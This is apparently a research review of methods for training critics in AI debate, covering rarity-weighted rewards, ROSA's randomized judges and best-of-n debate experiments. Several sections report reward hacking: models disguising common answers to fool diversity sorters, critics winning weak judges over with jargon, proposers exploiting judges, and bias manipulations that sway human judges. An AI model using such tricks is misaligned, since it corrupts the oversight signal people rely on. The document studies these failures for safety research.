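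They also re-created Hu and colleagues' method, with a compressed 32-billion-parameter sorter and α = 0.5. On AIME, up to k = 256, it scored 38.3, below GRPO's 39.9, while on HLE it did better than GRPO and slightly better than the cues. The group size, the sorter and the amount of training all differed from the original, so this isn't a clean replication, but the benefit looks sensitive to the set-up. Cues also suit competition mathematics unusually well, whereas a critic in a debate could trigger a keyword sorter just by using the keyword.

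### Two relatives

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, use the model's own probabilities instead of sorting. They trained a model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. GRPO improved pass@k up to about k = 16, but at large k the trained model did worse than the starting model. They compared the probabilities of sampled proofs before and after training and found that GRPO almost never made the rarest correct proofs more likely.

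Their unlikeliness reward ranks the G responses in a group from most likely (rank 0) to least likely and pays each correct one

$$r_i = 1-\beta\,\frac{G-\text{rank}_i}{G},\qquad \beta=0.25.$$

Incorrect responses still receive zero. In the group of six Ms, one R and one failure, R's advantage is about 0.8 and the Ms' advantages average 0.3 if R is the least likely text and the Ms are the most likely.

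Pass@k rose substantially at large k but fell slightly at k = 1 and 2. During one pass through 9,600 theorems, the untrained model solved 7,707, GRPO solved 7,860, and GRPO with the unlikeliness reward and a stronger KL penalty solved 8,023. GRPO with the same stronger penalty and two optimisation steps per batch instead of one, but no unlikeliness reward, solved 8,008. Most of the gain over standard GRPO therefore did not require rewarding rarity, although training was slower with the extra step.

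The problem for debate is that an unlikely text can express a likely idea. A strangely worded or longer statement of M can be less probable than a plain statement of R.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DARLING, which instead trains a classifier to decide whether two responses are equivalent in meaning. It then multiplies each response's reward by the share of the other responses that differ from it. Because DARLING does this before subtracting the group average, it can still favor rare critiques when every critique wins. With seven Ms and one R, each M gets a reward of 1/7 and R gets 1, so their advantages are −0.11 and 0.75.

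On four mathematics competitions, DARLING beat GRPO by 3.5 points at pass@1 and 7.6 at pass@128 with a 4-billion-parameter model, and by 1.9 and 10.2 with a 14-billion-parameter one. Li and colleagues also trained on ordinary chat requests, where a learned reward model gives graded and fallible scores, which makes this the closest of these experiments to training with a debate judge. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model won 55.2% of comparisons on a standard chat benchmark after DARLING, 48.7% after GRPO and 45.6% after training with the unlikeliness reward. DARLING also kept the number of distinct answers at the untrained model's level, while GRPO cut it by more than half. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation alone raised its win rate to 52.6%, which supports leaving that step out when scores are noisy.

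Both methods have newer counterparts. The unlikeliness reward is now a baseline in papers such as *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026), which shapes rewards by the rarity of each response. *Rewarding the Rare* replaced DARLING's trained classifier with a prompted sorter, and Cao and colleagues separated the sorting from the weighting. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) instead uses clipping to preserve the gradients of rare correct responses while still optimising pass@1.

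### Making one argument look like several

All of these methods reward a response for looking different, so a model can increase its reward by disguising a common response. Li and colleagues saw this when they replaced their classifier with a count of unusual word sequences. The model learned to insert text in other languages and remarks about how hard the problem was, and its pass@1 fell below GRPO's.

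Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, found that a model can also learn to exploit a prompted sorter, even though such a sorter should resist such crude tricks. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on MATH and gave each correct solution a bonus of 1/√n or 1/n, where n was the size of its cluster according to a 35-billion-parameter sorter. After training, that sorter and a second one not used in training each counted the strategies. The table gives the average number in 16 correct solutions.

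| Training | Sorter used in training | Independent sorter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.03 | 2.30 |
| GRPO | 1.70 | 1.79 |
| Bonus of 1/√n | 1.66 | 1.43 |
| Bonus of 1/n | 1.71 | 1.49 |

Rewarding variety with the 1/n bonus left the model with fewer strategies than plain GRPO did, by the independent sorter's count. The training sorter's count showed almost no difference. Pass@32 still rose slightly, from 64.4% with GRPO to 66.2% with the bonus, so a better pass@k score doesn't prove that a model has kept more strategies.

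The experiment used one small model and added the bonus to the reward, whereas Hu and colleagues multiply the advantage, so their method may be less prone to this loss. Lee and colleagues built on DIVER, a method that rewards correct solutions for unusual wording or equations. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced it. In Lee and colleagues' work, the loss had a visible cause, which was that about 81% of the growth in textual variety came from solutions that shared an approach.

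Even accidental sorting errors matter when R is rare. With M at 90%, a group of eight contains on average 7.2 Ms and 0.08 Rs. If the sorter wrongly separates each M from the others 2% of the time, groups contain nearly twice as many Ms mistaken for rare answers as real Rs. The two counts are equal at an error rate of 1.1%. Lee and colleagues' independent sorter disagreed with people on 2 of the 64 pairs their annotators found clear, or about 3%, and on 15% of all pairs.

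Random errors of this kind mostly add noise, because nothing in the text predicts them. A phrase that reliably makes M look new is worse, because training can reinforce it. The opposite mistake, grouping R with the Ms, removes R's extra weight. Cao and colleagues guard against false rarity by resetting the weights of single-member clusters that look anomalous, but such a rule could also cancel the reward for a genuine R.

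One partial defence is to check a claim of novelty against the text. *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* uses simple rules to confirm that a program follows its declared strategy before giving it a bonus. A debate trainer could likewise confirm that a critique attacks the step it names. This would catch a false label but not a reworded M.

### Rare tricks and missing refutations

Like the earlier objectives, rarity weighting treats a win as proof of correctness. If the seventh winning critique were an invented quotation instead of R, it would get six times the advantage of each valid M. Even for the medical tasks in *Rewarding the Rare*, a model assigned rewards by comparing the diagnosis with a known one, and a debate judge can't make that comparison.

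The damage may spread beyond one prompt. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) distinguishes exploits tied to a particular answer, which stay within the training set, from exploits tied to a form of response, such as an invented quotation, which carry over to new questions. It also finds that using a jury of judges does not remove a doubt its members share.

Rarity weights also barely help R when it is missing from the group. With seven Ms and one G, the step that took R to 0.85% in the earlier example lowers it from 1% to 0.77%, compared with 0.75% under GRPO. *F-GRPO* (2026) studies this failure and adjusts each group's weight according to its success rate. A lighter weight on groups that mostly succeed would slow R's decline but would not reinforce R.

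## Randomized objectives: rewarding a group across many possible judges

Coverage and rarity weights both depend on a second model to decide which critiques are really different. GX-Chen and colleagues, who argue that diversity bonuses can rank policies wrongly, get variety from disagreement among judges instead. Their method, ROSA (Randomized Objectives, Set Actions), draws a reward function at random, scores every response in the group with it and counts only the best score. In debate, a critique would earn credit by persuading a judge that no other critique in the group persuaded, without anyone having to define what makes two arguments different.

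### One judge never requires variety

Pass@k and max@k can slow the loss of alternatives, but neither requires a model to keep them. Suppose the judge always gives the same critique of a given answer the same score. No group can then score higher than the best available critique, and a critic that always writes that critique gets this score with every group. Some deterministic policy, one that puts all its probability on a single response, is therefore optimal for every k. If the judge accepts both M, the minor flaw, and R, the decisive refutation, a critic that always uses M already gets a perfect score under pass@k.

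Nishimori and colleagues make the same point with two actions with rewards of 0 and 1. A larger k slows training near the optimum, but the best policy is still to always pick the better action.

This holds for one transcript at a time. The critic reads the proposer's answer before replying, and an answer that divides by zero needs a different refutation from one that cites an invented source. A deterministic critic could therefore need hundreds of refutations, one for each kind of mistake, even though it always gives the same reply to the same answer.

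That weakens the case for variety somewhat. If the judge is fixed and training has already found the best refutation of an answer, the second-best one is no longer useful on that prompt. Alternatives matter before training has found the best refutation, or when the judge isn't known in advance. ROSA mainly addresses the second case.

### Two judges, two refutations

Let ρ be a probability distribution over reward functions. ROSA maximises

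$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_1,\dots,y_n\sim\pi}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\rho}\big[\max_i R(x,y_i)\big]\Big].$$

The order matters here: each judge picks its own favourite from the group, and only then does the objective average over judges.

Suppose two judges are equally likely. One accepts only refutation A and the other only refutation B. The critic uses A with probability p and B otherwise, and writes two critiques. A group with one of each will persuade either judge, while a group with two copies of the same refutation will persuade only one of them. The expected score is

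$$\tfrac12\big[1-(1-p)^2\big]+\tfrac12\big[1-p^2\big]=\tfrac12+p(1-p).$$

| Critic's policy | One judge scores the whole group | Judges averaged first | New judge for each critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| A 90%, B 10% | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| A 50%, B 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

A varied group of critiques earns a higher reward only when one judge applies the same standard to the whole group. Averaging the judges first gives every critique a score of 0.5, so the best of any two is also 0.5, whether or not their refutations differ. Drawing a new judge for each critique also removes the benefit of variety, because each critique then wins half the time whichever refutation it contains, and any two produce at least one win 75% of the time.

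In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used the reward in the middle column, sampling one frozen judge eight times per debate and taking the share of votes. This reduces noise but removes any reward for spread. Keeping the eight votes separate wouldn't restore that reward, because the third vote on one critique doesn't correspond to the third vote on another.

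With a shared judge, the objective also raises the probability of a refutation that has become rare. If B has fallen to 10%, its logit gets a gradient of 0.072. Under pass@2 with a single judge who accepts both refutations, the gradient would be zero. Keeping both refutations doesn't lower the critic's win rate in this example, because a single critique wins half the time whichever refutation it uses.

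### Credit for the judge nobody else persuaded

For judges with probabilities α₁, …, α_m, the gradient estimate from one group is

$$\hat g=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{m}\alpha_k\big[\max_j R_k(x,y_j)-\max_{j\neq i}R_k(x,y_j)\big]\Big)\nabla\log\pi(y_i).$$

The bracketed term is how much judge k's best score would drop if response i were missing. It applies the expected-improvement idea from max@k to each judge separately. In a group of seven As and one B, the B gets a weight of 0.5 because it alone persuades the second judge. Each A gets zero because the other six would still persuade the first judge.

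The estimate is unbiased, even if a trainer samples a few judges at each step instead of using them all, as long as each sampled judge scores the entire group. But the weights are sparse. If A and B are equally common and each group has eight critiques, only one group in sixteen contains a critique that receives credit.

GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the even split is no accident. Suppose m judges are equally likely and each accepts exactly one critique, different for every judge. If the critic uses judge i's critique with probability p_i, the objective is

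$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[1-(1-p_i)^n\big].$$

Raising p_i slightly increases the score by (n/m)(1 − p_i)^(n−1) per unit of probability. For n ≥ 2, this gain shrinks as p_i grows, so moving some probability from a more common critique to a rarer one raises the score. Only a policy that uses each critique with probability 1/m therefore gets the highest score. With n = 1, the gain is the same for every critique, so every mixture gets the same score.

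The same optimum provably holds for other ways of scoring a group, as long as each extra winning response raises the score, but by less than the one before. One such score is a softmax average, which gives higher rewards more weight without ignoring the rest. It still provides a training signal when several responses persuade the same judge.

The theorem's assumptions exclude an important case, in which some critique persuades every judge. The best policy then always uses that critique and drops the others. That seems right, but it means ROSA protects R only if R persuades a judge whom the more common critiques don't.

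### Unequal judges and group size

When the judges aren't equally likely, the group size affects the result more than one might expect. For two judges with weights α and 1 − α, the best policy satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\Big(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\Big)^{1/(n-1)}.$$

With groups of two (n = 2), the critic's mixture matches the judges' weights exactly, so the critic aims 10% of its critiques at a judge with a 10% weight. With n = 8, the critic aims 42% at the same judge. Always using the majority judge's refutation would win 90% of single-critique debates, while the best ROSA policy wins 82% with n = 2 and 56% with n = 8. The paper's claim that diversity doesn't reduce expected reward therefore holds for equally likely judges but not in general.

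When groups are small, the best policy can be too narrow. With three judges weighted 60%, 30% and 10%, the best policy for n = 2 never uses the third judge's refutation. For n = 8, it uses the three refutations about 41%, 35% and 24% of the time.

Group size also affects how fast the critic learns. If the objective is nearly flat around the even split, a policy that has drifted slightly gets little push back, so GX-Chen and colleagues calculate the curvature at that point. For a fixed number of judges m, the curvature is proportional to n(n − 1)(1 − 1/m)^(n−2), where n is the group size. This peaks near n = 2m when m is large, and they suggest keeping n between 2 and 2m. With two judges, the pull towards the even split is strongest for groups of three or four, and for groups of sixteen it is less than 1% as strong as for pairs.

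The comparison reverses far from the even split. When B is at 1%, the slope of the objective is 0.98 for n = 2 and 3.73 for n = 8. Larger groups are therefore better for recovering a rare refutation, while smaller groups are better for balancing two common ones. Starting with large groups and shrinking them might combine both advantages, similar to annealing k.

### From parity puzzles to noisy judges

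The simplest training experiment used two opposed reward functions. A tiny transformer read three integers and wrote five more. One reward function gave +1 if all five had the same parity (odd or even) as the last integer in the prompt, −1 if all had the opposite parity and 0 if they were mixed. The other gave the negative of that reward. The two rewards average to zero for every output, so the model learned nothing from ordinary policy gradients or from a multiplicative diversity bonus. With ROSA and 16 samples per prompt, it reached about 50% accuracy in one try and produced both kinds of answer as the number of tries grew.

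A second toy problem had six reward functions, each preferring a different curve on a plane. One had a weight of 30%, two had 20% each and three had 10% each. Ordinary training with a small entropy bonus settled on the highest-weighted curves, and a large bonus spread probability over actions that no reward function favoured. With groups of eight, ROSA covered all six curves roughly in proportion to their weights. For well-separated curves, the theory predicts shares of about 25% for the first, 20% for each of the next two and 12% for each of the last three, so the shares are only slightly more even than the weights when there are nearly as many reward functions as samples.

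The language-model experiments used Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, trained on 7,500 MATH problems. In the first experiment, four equally likely reward functions each rewarded correct answers in one length range: up to 400 characters, 400 to 1,600, 1,600 to 4,000, or more than 4,000. The model wrote eight solutions per problem. Ordinary training produced mostly answers of 400 to 1,600 characters, while ROSA produced correct answers in all four ranges with the same overall pass@k.

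This shows that the method works, but the trained model met the reward for length by padding. For a one-line exercise with complex numbers, it wrote one solution of 196 characters and another of 4,245. The long one repeats the same two steps several times and adds paragraphs on why imaginary numbers matter.

In the experiment closest to debate, each problem had a panel of eight judges. A judge gave a reward of 1 if the response matched its target answer, but only six, three or one of the eight had the right target, depending on the setting, and the model wasn't told which. ROSA performed better than ordinary policy gradients in all three settings. Models trained with ROSA also had higher pass@k on AIME 2025, which wasn't used in training.

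ROSA also beat two cautious ways of combining the judges, but those comparisons are weaker evidence. Taking the lowest of the eight scores gives a right answer zero if any judge rejects it. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean gives a right answer 0.32 when six judges are correct, but −0.11 when three are and −0.21 when only one is. An answer that no judge accepts gets zero, so in the two noisier settings this second baseline scored right answers lower than answers that every judge rejected.

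ROSA's advantage over ordinary training is more surprising, because the theory predicts that ROSA should do worse. If the two mistaken judges out of eight each had a different target, the ideal ROSA policy for groups of eight would give the right answer only 44% of the time, while the ideal policy under ordinary training would always give it. The model probably couldn't learn the wrong targets because, unlike right answers, they didn't follow from the problem and had no pattern that carried over to the next one. A debate judge's mistakes may well have a pattern, such as favoring jargon, and the critic can then learn to cater to it.

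### Varying the judges in a debate

Judges could differ in their standard of proof, their instructions or the model behind them, and these have quite different effects on the critic.

Courts already use several *standards of proof*. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) describes burden-of-proof rules, which determine who loses when a fact stays unproven, and the higher threshold that applies in criminal cases. A trainer could tell one judge to accept a critique that is probably right and another to require proof beyond reasonable doubt. But if the judges rank critiques the same way and differ only in their thresholds, ROSA adds nothing to max@k. Suppose every judge accepts R and 60% accept M. A group then scores 1 if it contains R and 0.6 if M is its best critique, the same graded scores as in the running example. The critic gets a higher reward for R than for M, but the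 best policy is again deterministic.

The objective requires variety only if the judges disagree about which critique is better. Giving them different instructions can create that disagreement. One might check whether each step follows from the last, and another whether the cited sources support the claims. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) offers a way to build a distribution of differing judges by splitting a reward into parts, such as individual test cases or rating criteria. GX-Chen and colleagues show that its objective is a special case of theirs, in which each reward function weights the parts at random. A debate rubric could be split the same way.

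*Judge models.* Different models often make the same errors, so adding judges provides less independent evidence than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten judges, built from five open models with two prompt styles, provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Three frontier judges from different companies were right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that all nine members of a panel were wrong together on 5.1% of items.

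Whichever kind of variation a trainer uses, the critic mustn't know which judge it will get. If the prompt names the judge, the judge's identity becomes part of the transcript, and the best policy is again a single critique, tailored to that judge.

### Real uncertainty or a poor judge?

Covering several judges makes sense when their disagreement reflects something the critic can't settle. For example, one judge may follow an algebraic refutation while another needs a numerical counterexample, though both critiques expose a real flaw. Judges may also reasonably differ on whether a missing control group invalidates a study's conclusion. In either case, a critic that learned only one argument would lose debates it should have won.

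ROSA rewards an argument just as readily when only a poor judge accepts it. Suppose R persuades the competent judges, who have 90% of the weight, and technical jargon persuades only the other 10%. By the earlier calculation, the best policy for groups of eight uses jargon in 42% of its critiques, whereas the best policy under ordinary training uses none. If R also persuades the poor judges, the best policy no longer uses jargon, but R isn't guaranteed to persuade them.

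There is direct evidence that such arguments work on people. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, wrote debates about detective stories and added anchoring, fallacies, jargon or extra length to one side. They kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and moved none away. Among 369 human judges, the manipulations shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right. This filter resembles ROSA's rule for giving credit, since one persuaded judge is enough.

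Giving judges different beliefs can create the same problem. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used prompts to give AI judges either a correct or a false belief about a topic. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, reading a debate raised the accuracy of the correctly informed judges from 91.2% to 97.1% and lowered that of the misinformed judges from 10.9% to 3.9%. The two kinds of judge disagree a great deal, but because of their prompts. A critic trained to persuade both kinds would learn to argue for falsehoods.

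Disagreement among judges is suspect because adding weaker models easily produces it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) finds that strong and weak judges fail in different ways, and that strong judges err mostly by accepting wrong answers. When Hossain and colleagues added five open models to a panel of six frontier ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, but the average judge's accuracy fell from 89% to 78%. The majority vote still improved slightly, from 90.0% to 91.5%, because good judges could outvote bad ones. ROSA lacks this safeguard because it rewards the critic for satisfying each judge separately.

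*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) treats disagreement in the opposite way. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions with two AI judges. Averaging the judges gave a score of 0.307 on a health benchmark, below the 0.338 from the better judge alone. The score rose to 0.347 when they ignored the roughly 5% of responses on which the judges disagreed most. The gain over the single judge is small, but it suggests that strong disagreement there more often reflected error than two defensible views. The same rule would discard R whenever only one judge could follow it.

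A debate trainer would need to tell these cases apart, perhaps by testing each judge on debates with known outcomes and measuring how often it accepts bad critiques of correct answers. Lowering a bad judge's weight may not be enough, because a judge with 10% of the weight still has a lot of influence in groups of eight. Removing the judge or using pairs of critiques looks safer. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky similarly warn in *RoPoLL* that a single corrupted judge can bias ordinary polling without limit.

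The distribution over judges should also change as evidence comes in. In bandit simulations with ten actions, Nishimori and colleagues updated their beliefs about the rewards after every choice, and the objective explored about as efficiently as standard methods. As it became clear which action was best, there was no longer a reason to vary the choice. A fixed panel of judges isn't updated in this way, so its weaker members would keep rewarding bad arguments throughout training.

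*dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* instead assumes that the judge is wrong on a small fraction of questions, though nobody knows which ones, and lets the critic tamper with some of the judge's answers. The proposer then needs a case that holds up despite those errors, which is a stricter requirement than having one argument ready for each possible judge.

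## Best-of-n debate: judging an answer by the strongest of several critiques

Every objective so far changes what the critic learns from a group of critiques. A trainer could also use the group to train the proposer, by scoring its answer against the strongest critique instead of a random one. A flawed answer then loses whenever any critique in the group refutes it, even if the critic rarely writes that refutation. The table shows how often a flawed answer faces a critique that refutes it.

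| Probability of the refutation | 1 critique | 8 critiques | 10 critiques | 50 critiques | 100 critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% (R) | 1% | 7.7% | 9.6% | 39% | 63% |
| 10% | 10% | 57% | 65% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 30% | 94% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If only R can beat the answer, the proposer wins 99% of debates against one critique and 37% against the best of 100.

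### Rewarding the critic or penalising the proposer

Max@k can make R more likely in future, but if the proposer still faces only one critique per debate, the flawed answer keeps winning until R becomes common.

Penalising the proposer by the strongest critique works immediately, but it doesn't train the critic. If the critic is trained on mean reward, M can displace R. Once R's probability has fallen to 0.1%, a sample of 100 critiques will include it less than 10% of the time.

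Best-of-n debate fits well with set-level rewards because critic training already samples a group of critiques of the same answer. The highest score in the group can be the critic's set-level reward, and one minus that score can be the proposer's. This needs no extra samples and keeps the game zero-sum. If only one side's reward used the maximum, the game would no longer be zero-sum, because the two rewards would be based on different scores.

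Averaging the group's scores instead would give the proposer a steadier reward, but R would still reduce that reward by only 1% on average, however large the group.

### What correct answers pay

A correct answer also has to survive the strongest critique, and it can lose if the judge makes a mistake. Suppose each critique has a 1% chance of defeating a flawed answer and a 0.2% chance of fooling the judge into rejecting a correct one. Against 100 critiques, the flawed answer survives 37% of the time and the correct one 82%. If the judge's error rate is 2% instead, the correct answer survives only 13% of the time, and extra critiques push the proposer towards the flawed answer. The judge therefore has to be more reliable when valid refutations are rarer.

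Researchers have measured this trade-off in proof checking, where the same model often acts as both critic and judge. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5-mini on 1,000 graded solutions to olympiad problems, rejecting a proof if any of several checks found a flaw. With a single check, the model accepted 91.7% of the correct proofs and, judging by its overall score, caught about 66% of the flawed ones. With up to seven checks, some on smaller pieces of the proof, it accepted 85.0% of the correct proofs and caught 81.6% of the flawed ones. On a 300-solution subset, majority voting over repeated checks made almost no difference, because the vote misses any error that most checks miss.

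Some apparent false alarms pointed to real errors. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that the human graders had passed and GPT-5-mini had rejected. Ten contained critical errors, and the model's objection was nonsense in only four. For a weaker model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 such objections were nonsense.

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) used the same rejection rule after splitting each proof into self-contained parts. They point out that an extra run can add objections but never remove one, so the checker catches more errors while its objections tend to become less reliable. Their method also uses a separate model to discard typos and harmless ambiguities before the verdict. A debate judge would have to do this filtering too, and would have more to discard, because a critic rewarded only for winning has a reason to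 object to every answer, while a proof checker can report that it found nothing.

### Earlier uses of selection in debate

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used best-of-n to make debaters more persuasive without training them. The debates were about short stories that the judge couldn't read. Each debater wrote up to 32 versions of an argument, and a second model picked the most persuasive. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but greater persuasiveness made judges less accurate when a single model argued alone for an assigned answer. The strongest debater stopped improving beyond 16 samples, though the run with 32 also used a higher temperature.

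*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) covered nine tasks, six of which hid no text from the judge. The debater, Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose the most persuasive of four of its own arguments. This improved its rating against other debaters but did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues call this a mildly negative sign for debate training, because they treat best-of-n as a stand-in for training. One plausible reason for the different results is that when a story is hidden from the judge, selection can find a decisive quotation that the judge would not otherwise see.

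In both studies, selection strengthened the honest and dishonest debaters, and the researchers measured whether the judge reached the right verdict. Neither study shows whether a proposer would learn to give better answers.

### The nested calculation

In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-n to study that question. For each problem, they sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The sampling took about 52,500 calls to the debater model and cost about $500 per problem, and judging cost about $3 more. A weaker model judged every transcript by answering "yes" or "no" to whether the solution was correct. The proposer's score was the probability the judge gave to "yes", divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

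With these scores, they could calculate the effect of selection without sampling anything more. Rank the 50 critiques of a solution from weakest (1) to strongest (50), where the strongest leaves the proposer with the lowest score. If the critic drew m of them at random, with replacement, and kept the strongest, it would use the critique of rank i with probability

$$w_i^{(m)}=\Big(\frac{i}{50}\Big)^m-\Big(\frac{i-1}{50}\Big)^m.$$

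The first term is the probability that no draw ranks above i, and the second is the probability that every draw ranks below i. When m = 1, each critique has a 2% chance. When m = 10, the strongest has an 18% chance and the top five together have a 65% chance.

The calculation then works outwards from the critic to the proposer:

1. For each solution, average the proposer's scores using the critic's weights. This gives the solution's value against a best-of-m critic.
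2. Rank the 50 solutions by value and apply the same formula with n in place of m, so that the proposer favours solutions that survive.
3. Add up the weights of the correct solutions. The total is the proposer's accuracy, or the chance that the solution it selects is right.

When there are rebuttals, an earlier step picks those that help the proposer most.

Suppose one critique in 50 lowers a flawed solution's score to 0 and the other 49 leave it at 0.9, while a correct solution scores 0.85 against every critique. With one sampled critique (m = 1), the flawed solution has an expected score of 0.882 and ranks higher. With the strongest of ten (m = 10), its expected score falls to 0.735 and the correct solution ranks higher. Critic selection can improve accuracy only by changing the ranking in this way. If every solution loses the same amount, the proposer's choice stays the same.

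### Results on 28 problems

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater and Qwen3.6-35B as the judge. Ten of the 28 problems came from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest tasks. The rest came from ARC-AGI-1 and miniF2F, a set of theorems to prove in Lean. Arcadia Alignment chose problems that Sonnet solved more than 5% but no more than 60% of the time.

The proposer first selected solutions using the judge alone. On LiveCodeBench, more selection raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy, which is judge hacking. On ARC-AGI-1, more selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critic countered the judge hacking, raising accuracy and lowering the proposer's win rate on LiveCodeBench and miniF2F. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1 but lowered it on miniF2F.

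However, using the strongest of ten critiques did not significantly change accuracy on any of the three sets, and neither did optimising the rebuttals. These results held across three judge models and in a further test on 30 problems chosen at random from those Sonnet solved sometimes but not always. On LiveCodeBench, they also held when the judge could reason before answering.

On LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, the proposer did better with debate than with a thinking budget as long as the longest debate, so the benefit of adding debate rounds there didn't come only from the extra text. On miniF2F, the extra thinking helped more than debate did.

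### Two programs and their critics

The results differed between problems in ways the averages don't show. Selecting the strongest critique did improve accuracy on five of the ten LiveCodeBench problems. The stronger critiques on these problems tended to include a specific input that made the program fail, and the critic could find such an input only some of the time.

One of these problems asks how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a tree with N arms of length M. The proposer had guessed a formula that fitted the sample case. In a weak critique, the critic tried several small cases and decided that the formula matched each one "accidentally", and the proposer scored 0.59. In a strong critique, the critic claimed that for two arms of length one the formula gives 6 when the correct answer is 4, and the proposer's score fell to zero.

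The formula is indeed wrong for that input, but the correct answer is 5, because it takes one step to reach the first tip and then four more on average to reach the other. The winning critique has the right test case but the wrong arithmetic. The same argument would also have counted against the correct formula. Selecting by the judge's score rewards a confident counterexample whether or not its calculation is correct, which is one way the judge's errors affect which critique is selected.

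On another problem, selection reduced accuracy. The proposer's program used a search that works only if costs fall to a single minimum and then rise. The critic named this flaw but never found an input that made the program fail. One of its examples even had the troublesome shape, with costs of 9, 10 and 8, but the critic calculated the middle cost as 7 and concluded that the search worked there. (The input was too small to make the program fail, but it pointed in the right direction.)

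Arcadia Alignment turned off the debaters' hidden reasoning to save money, so both critiques read like someone thinking aloud. The critic often proposed and withdrew several flaws before finding a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust it. A critic that could check its claims privately might find more refutations and present them better, so these results probably understate how well current models can critique.

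### Why the strongest critique added so little

Selection had to beat a stronger baseline than an ordinary debate, because setting m = 1 averages the scores from all 50 critiques of a solution, whereas an ordinary debate would give it only one. A refutation that appears once in those 50 therefore lowers the solution's value a little, and the averaging removes most of the luck in which critique the solution faces.

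A follow-up comment on the Arcadia Alignment post reports that averaging over more critiques and rebuttals improved accuracy a great deal, while using the same samples to find the most damaging critique added very little, except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals. The main result is therefore that the most damaging of many critiques gives the proposer little more information than their average, which doesn't imply that one critique is as good as ten.

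Noise could also hide a modest benefit. With m = 10, most of the weight falls on a few critiques, so the estimate is roughly as noisy as a plain average of nine or ten critiques instead of 50. The experiment also used only ten LiveCodeBench problems. When the researchers resampled the problems, solutions and critiques to estimate the uncertainty, they couldn't tell whether the apparent gain on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals was real. They say it is unresolved whether optimising the critic helps.

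Easy problems may explain part of the result. With rebuttals, accuracy on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1 was already close to its ceiling, which left the critic little to improve. Too little optimization pressure on the proposer seems at least as likely an explanation. Selecting from 20 solutions was enough to exploit a judge working alone, but with a critic, accuracy was mostly still rising at 20, so a better critic had little exploitation to prevent. Reinforcement learning would push the proposer much further and might teach it tricks that work across many problems. This experiment can't test for such tricks because it never updates the model.

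The refutations may also have been common already. If 30% of critiques refute a flawed solution, a judge can detect the flaw from their average score without selecting the strongest one. This probably holds for some of the problems, but not for the five on which finding a counterexample was at the limit of the critic's ability.

The experiment is not a good test of R under any of these explanations. Taking the best of ten critiques helps most when each critique has about a 23% chance of containing the refutation, because the chance that at least one contains it is then 70 percentage points higher. For a refutation with a 1% chance, the increase is under nine points. With 50 critiques per solution, a refutation that rare would be missing from the sample for three solutions in five, and no choice of m could recover it for those solutions.

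Arcadia Alignment present a positive result from best-of-n as necessary, though not sufficient, for reinforcement learning to work. That requirement seems too strict for the critic, because best-of-n can only choose among critiques that the starting model already writes. A trained critic might learn to calculate counterexamples more reliably, and so refute programs that none of its original 50 critiques could.

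### When a critic helps the judge

Choosing the strongest critique by a judge's score works only if the judge can recognise a good critique. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026, tested when critics improve a weaker judge's verdicts on code and logic puzzles. The critic could agree or disagree with the proposer's answer, and the baseline was a judge who heard only the proposer defending it. The paper scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages performance on correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

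Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and had no effect on the other two. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones than the judge was when it saw only the answer, and the judges checked the critic's claims. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic instead of checking its claims. For one of these pairs, the share of reviewed correct verdicts in which judges did their own checking fell from 67% to 82% without a critic to 16% to 31% with one. In all five pairs, the debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage alone isn't enough for debate to help.

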